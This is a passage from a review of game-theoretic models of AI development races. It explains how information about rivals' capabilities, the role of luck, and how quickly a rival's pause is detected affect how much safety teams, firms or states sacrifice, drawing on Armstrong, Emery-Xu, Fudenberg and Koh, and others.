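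If each team knows only its own capability *x*, the paper's formula gives a safety level *s* of *x*/2, so weaker teams take more risk. If each also knows the other's capability, the lead limits how careful the leader can be, and its *s* equals the gap between them, up to a maximum of 1. The trailing team would give up all its safety to win, because it has nothing to lose if its rival is going to succeed.

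| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 20 percent | 80 percent |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 20 percent | 0 |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33 percent | 42 percent |

Knowing a rival's capability improves safety when one team is far ahead, because the leader is under less pressure. When the teams are close, this knowledge leads the leader to give up safety to stay ahead. In this example, the second effect is larger on average.

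Sharing information can also lower the risk. If *e* and µ are both 0.5, the average risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when each also knows the other's. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information in some races and keep it secret in others. They find that the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but a government could hardly avoid knowing how capable its own researchers are.

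Secrecy around AI projects may not last. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review by Hatz (2025), describes Toby Ord's argument that spies would carry ideas out of even the most secure AI project, as they did from the American atomic bomb programme. It also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who warn that secrecy can undermine the trust that cooperation needs.

### A race that depends partly on luck

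Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. In their model, a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* is what they call the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 60 percent chance of winning if *m* is 2 and 88 percent if *m* is 10.

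If luck matters a lot, states gain little by cutting safety, so they take fewer risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example, with *e* at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, in which shared knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6. They think races become more decisive as researchers learn what works. Openness would then help most early on, while nobody is sure how to build the technology, and might do harm near the end.

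Their historical examples are less convincing than the mathematics. They blame fear of a missile gap for the American build-up after 1957, and think the Soviet Union might have prevented it by credibly showing how many missiles it had. But most of the build-up came after 1961, when Washington knew the gap did not exist. They also quote Albert Einstein, who said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In their notes, they add that the American programme kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

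People may not behave as the model predicts either. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a state that knows it is far behind to compete less. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simple race chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move. The experiment gives some reason to doubt the prediction, though unsafe development in the game offered a way to catch up, which a state far behind might not have.

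### Seeing that a rival has stopped

In these models, each side decides about safety only once, so it cannot respond to what a rival does. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could have a different role in a longer race where agreements are possible. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied such a race in *Racing to Ruin*. They quote Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

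In this model, two firms develop a technology that earns more as it improves but may also cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm decides when to stop development permanently. At some point the risk becomes so high that a firm would not continue even if its rival had stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go past that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. But if the firms learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, the one that stops first falls behind for a long time. Both may then race until disaster strikes, although each would have stopped if it had been sure the other would too.

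Faster detection does not always help. Suppose each firm suspects, but is not convinced, that its rival is reckless and will never stop. Somewhat faster detection lets a firm wait for its rival to stop first without losing much, so both may wait. Stopping early becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

A second paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, models firms that can slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race regardless of what they know about each other, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is higher, they can both keep pace with safety research, but hidden progress makes this harder. Suppose a firm at full speed advances by 1 unit a year and safety research by 0.4. A firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead of 0.3 over a rival that keeps pace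 with safety research. If the rival can see the firm's progress after one month, the lead is only 0.05.

In this model, the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described might help if it sped up safety research, because faster safety research makes mutual restraint possible in more cases. But even very fast safety research does not rule out a race. Fudenberg and Koh wrote mainly about companies, which they assume care only about profit, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

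In other models, some doubt can be useful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a moratorium on superintelligence is stable in more cases when countries are less sure who is ahead, presumably because a country that might be losing has more reason to stop. The paper's own model leaves out this uncertainty. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the important unknown is whether a country that wins would use its decisive advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. Even a perfect report on that country's progress would not resolve that uncertainty.

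These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models concern different information. A government can be driven to hurry by learning that a rival is just behind, but it can also safely slow down if it learns quickly that the rival has done so, provided both governments would rather stop together than win. Advance notice of a large training run would give a government early warning that its rival was not holding back, but it might also show who was ahead.
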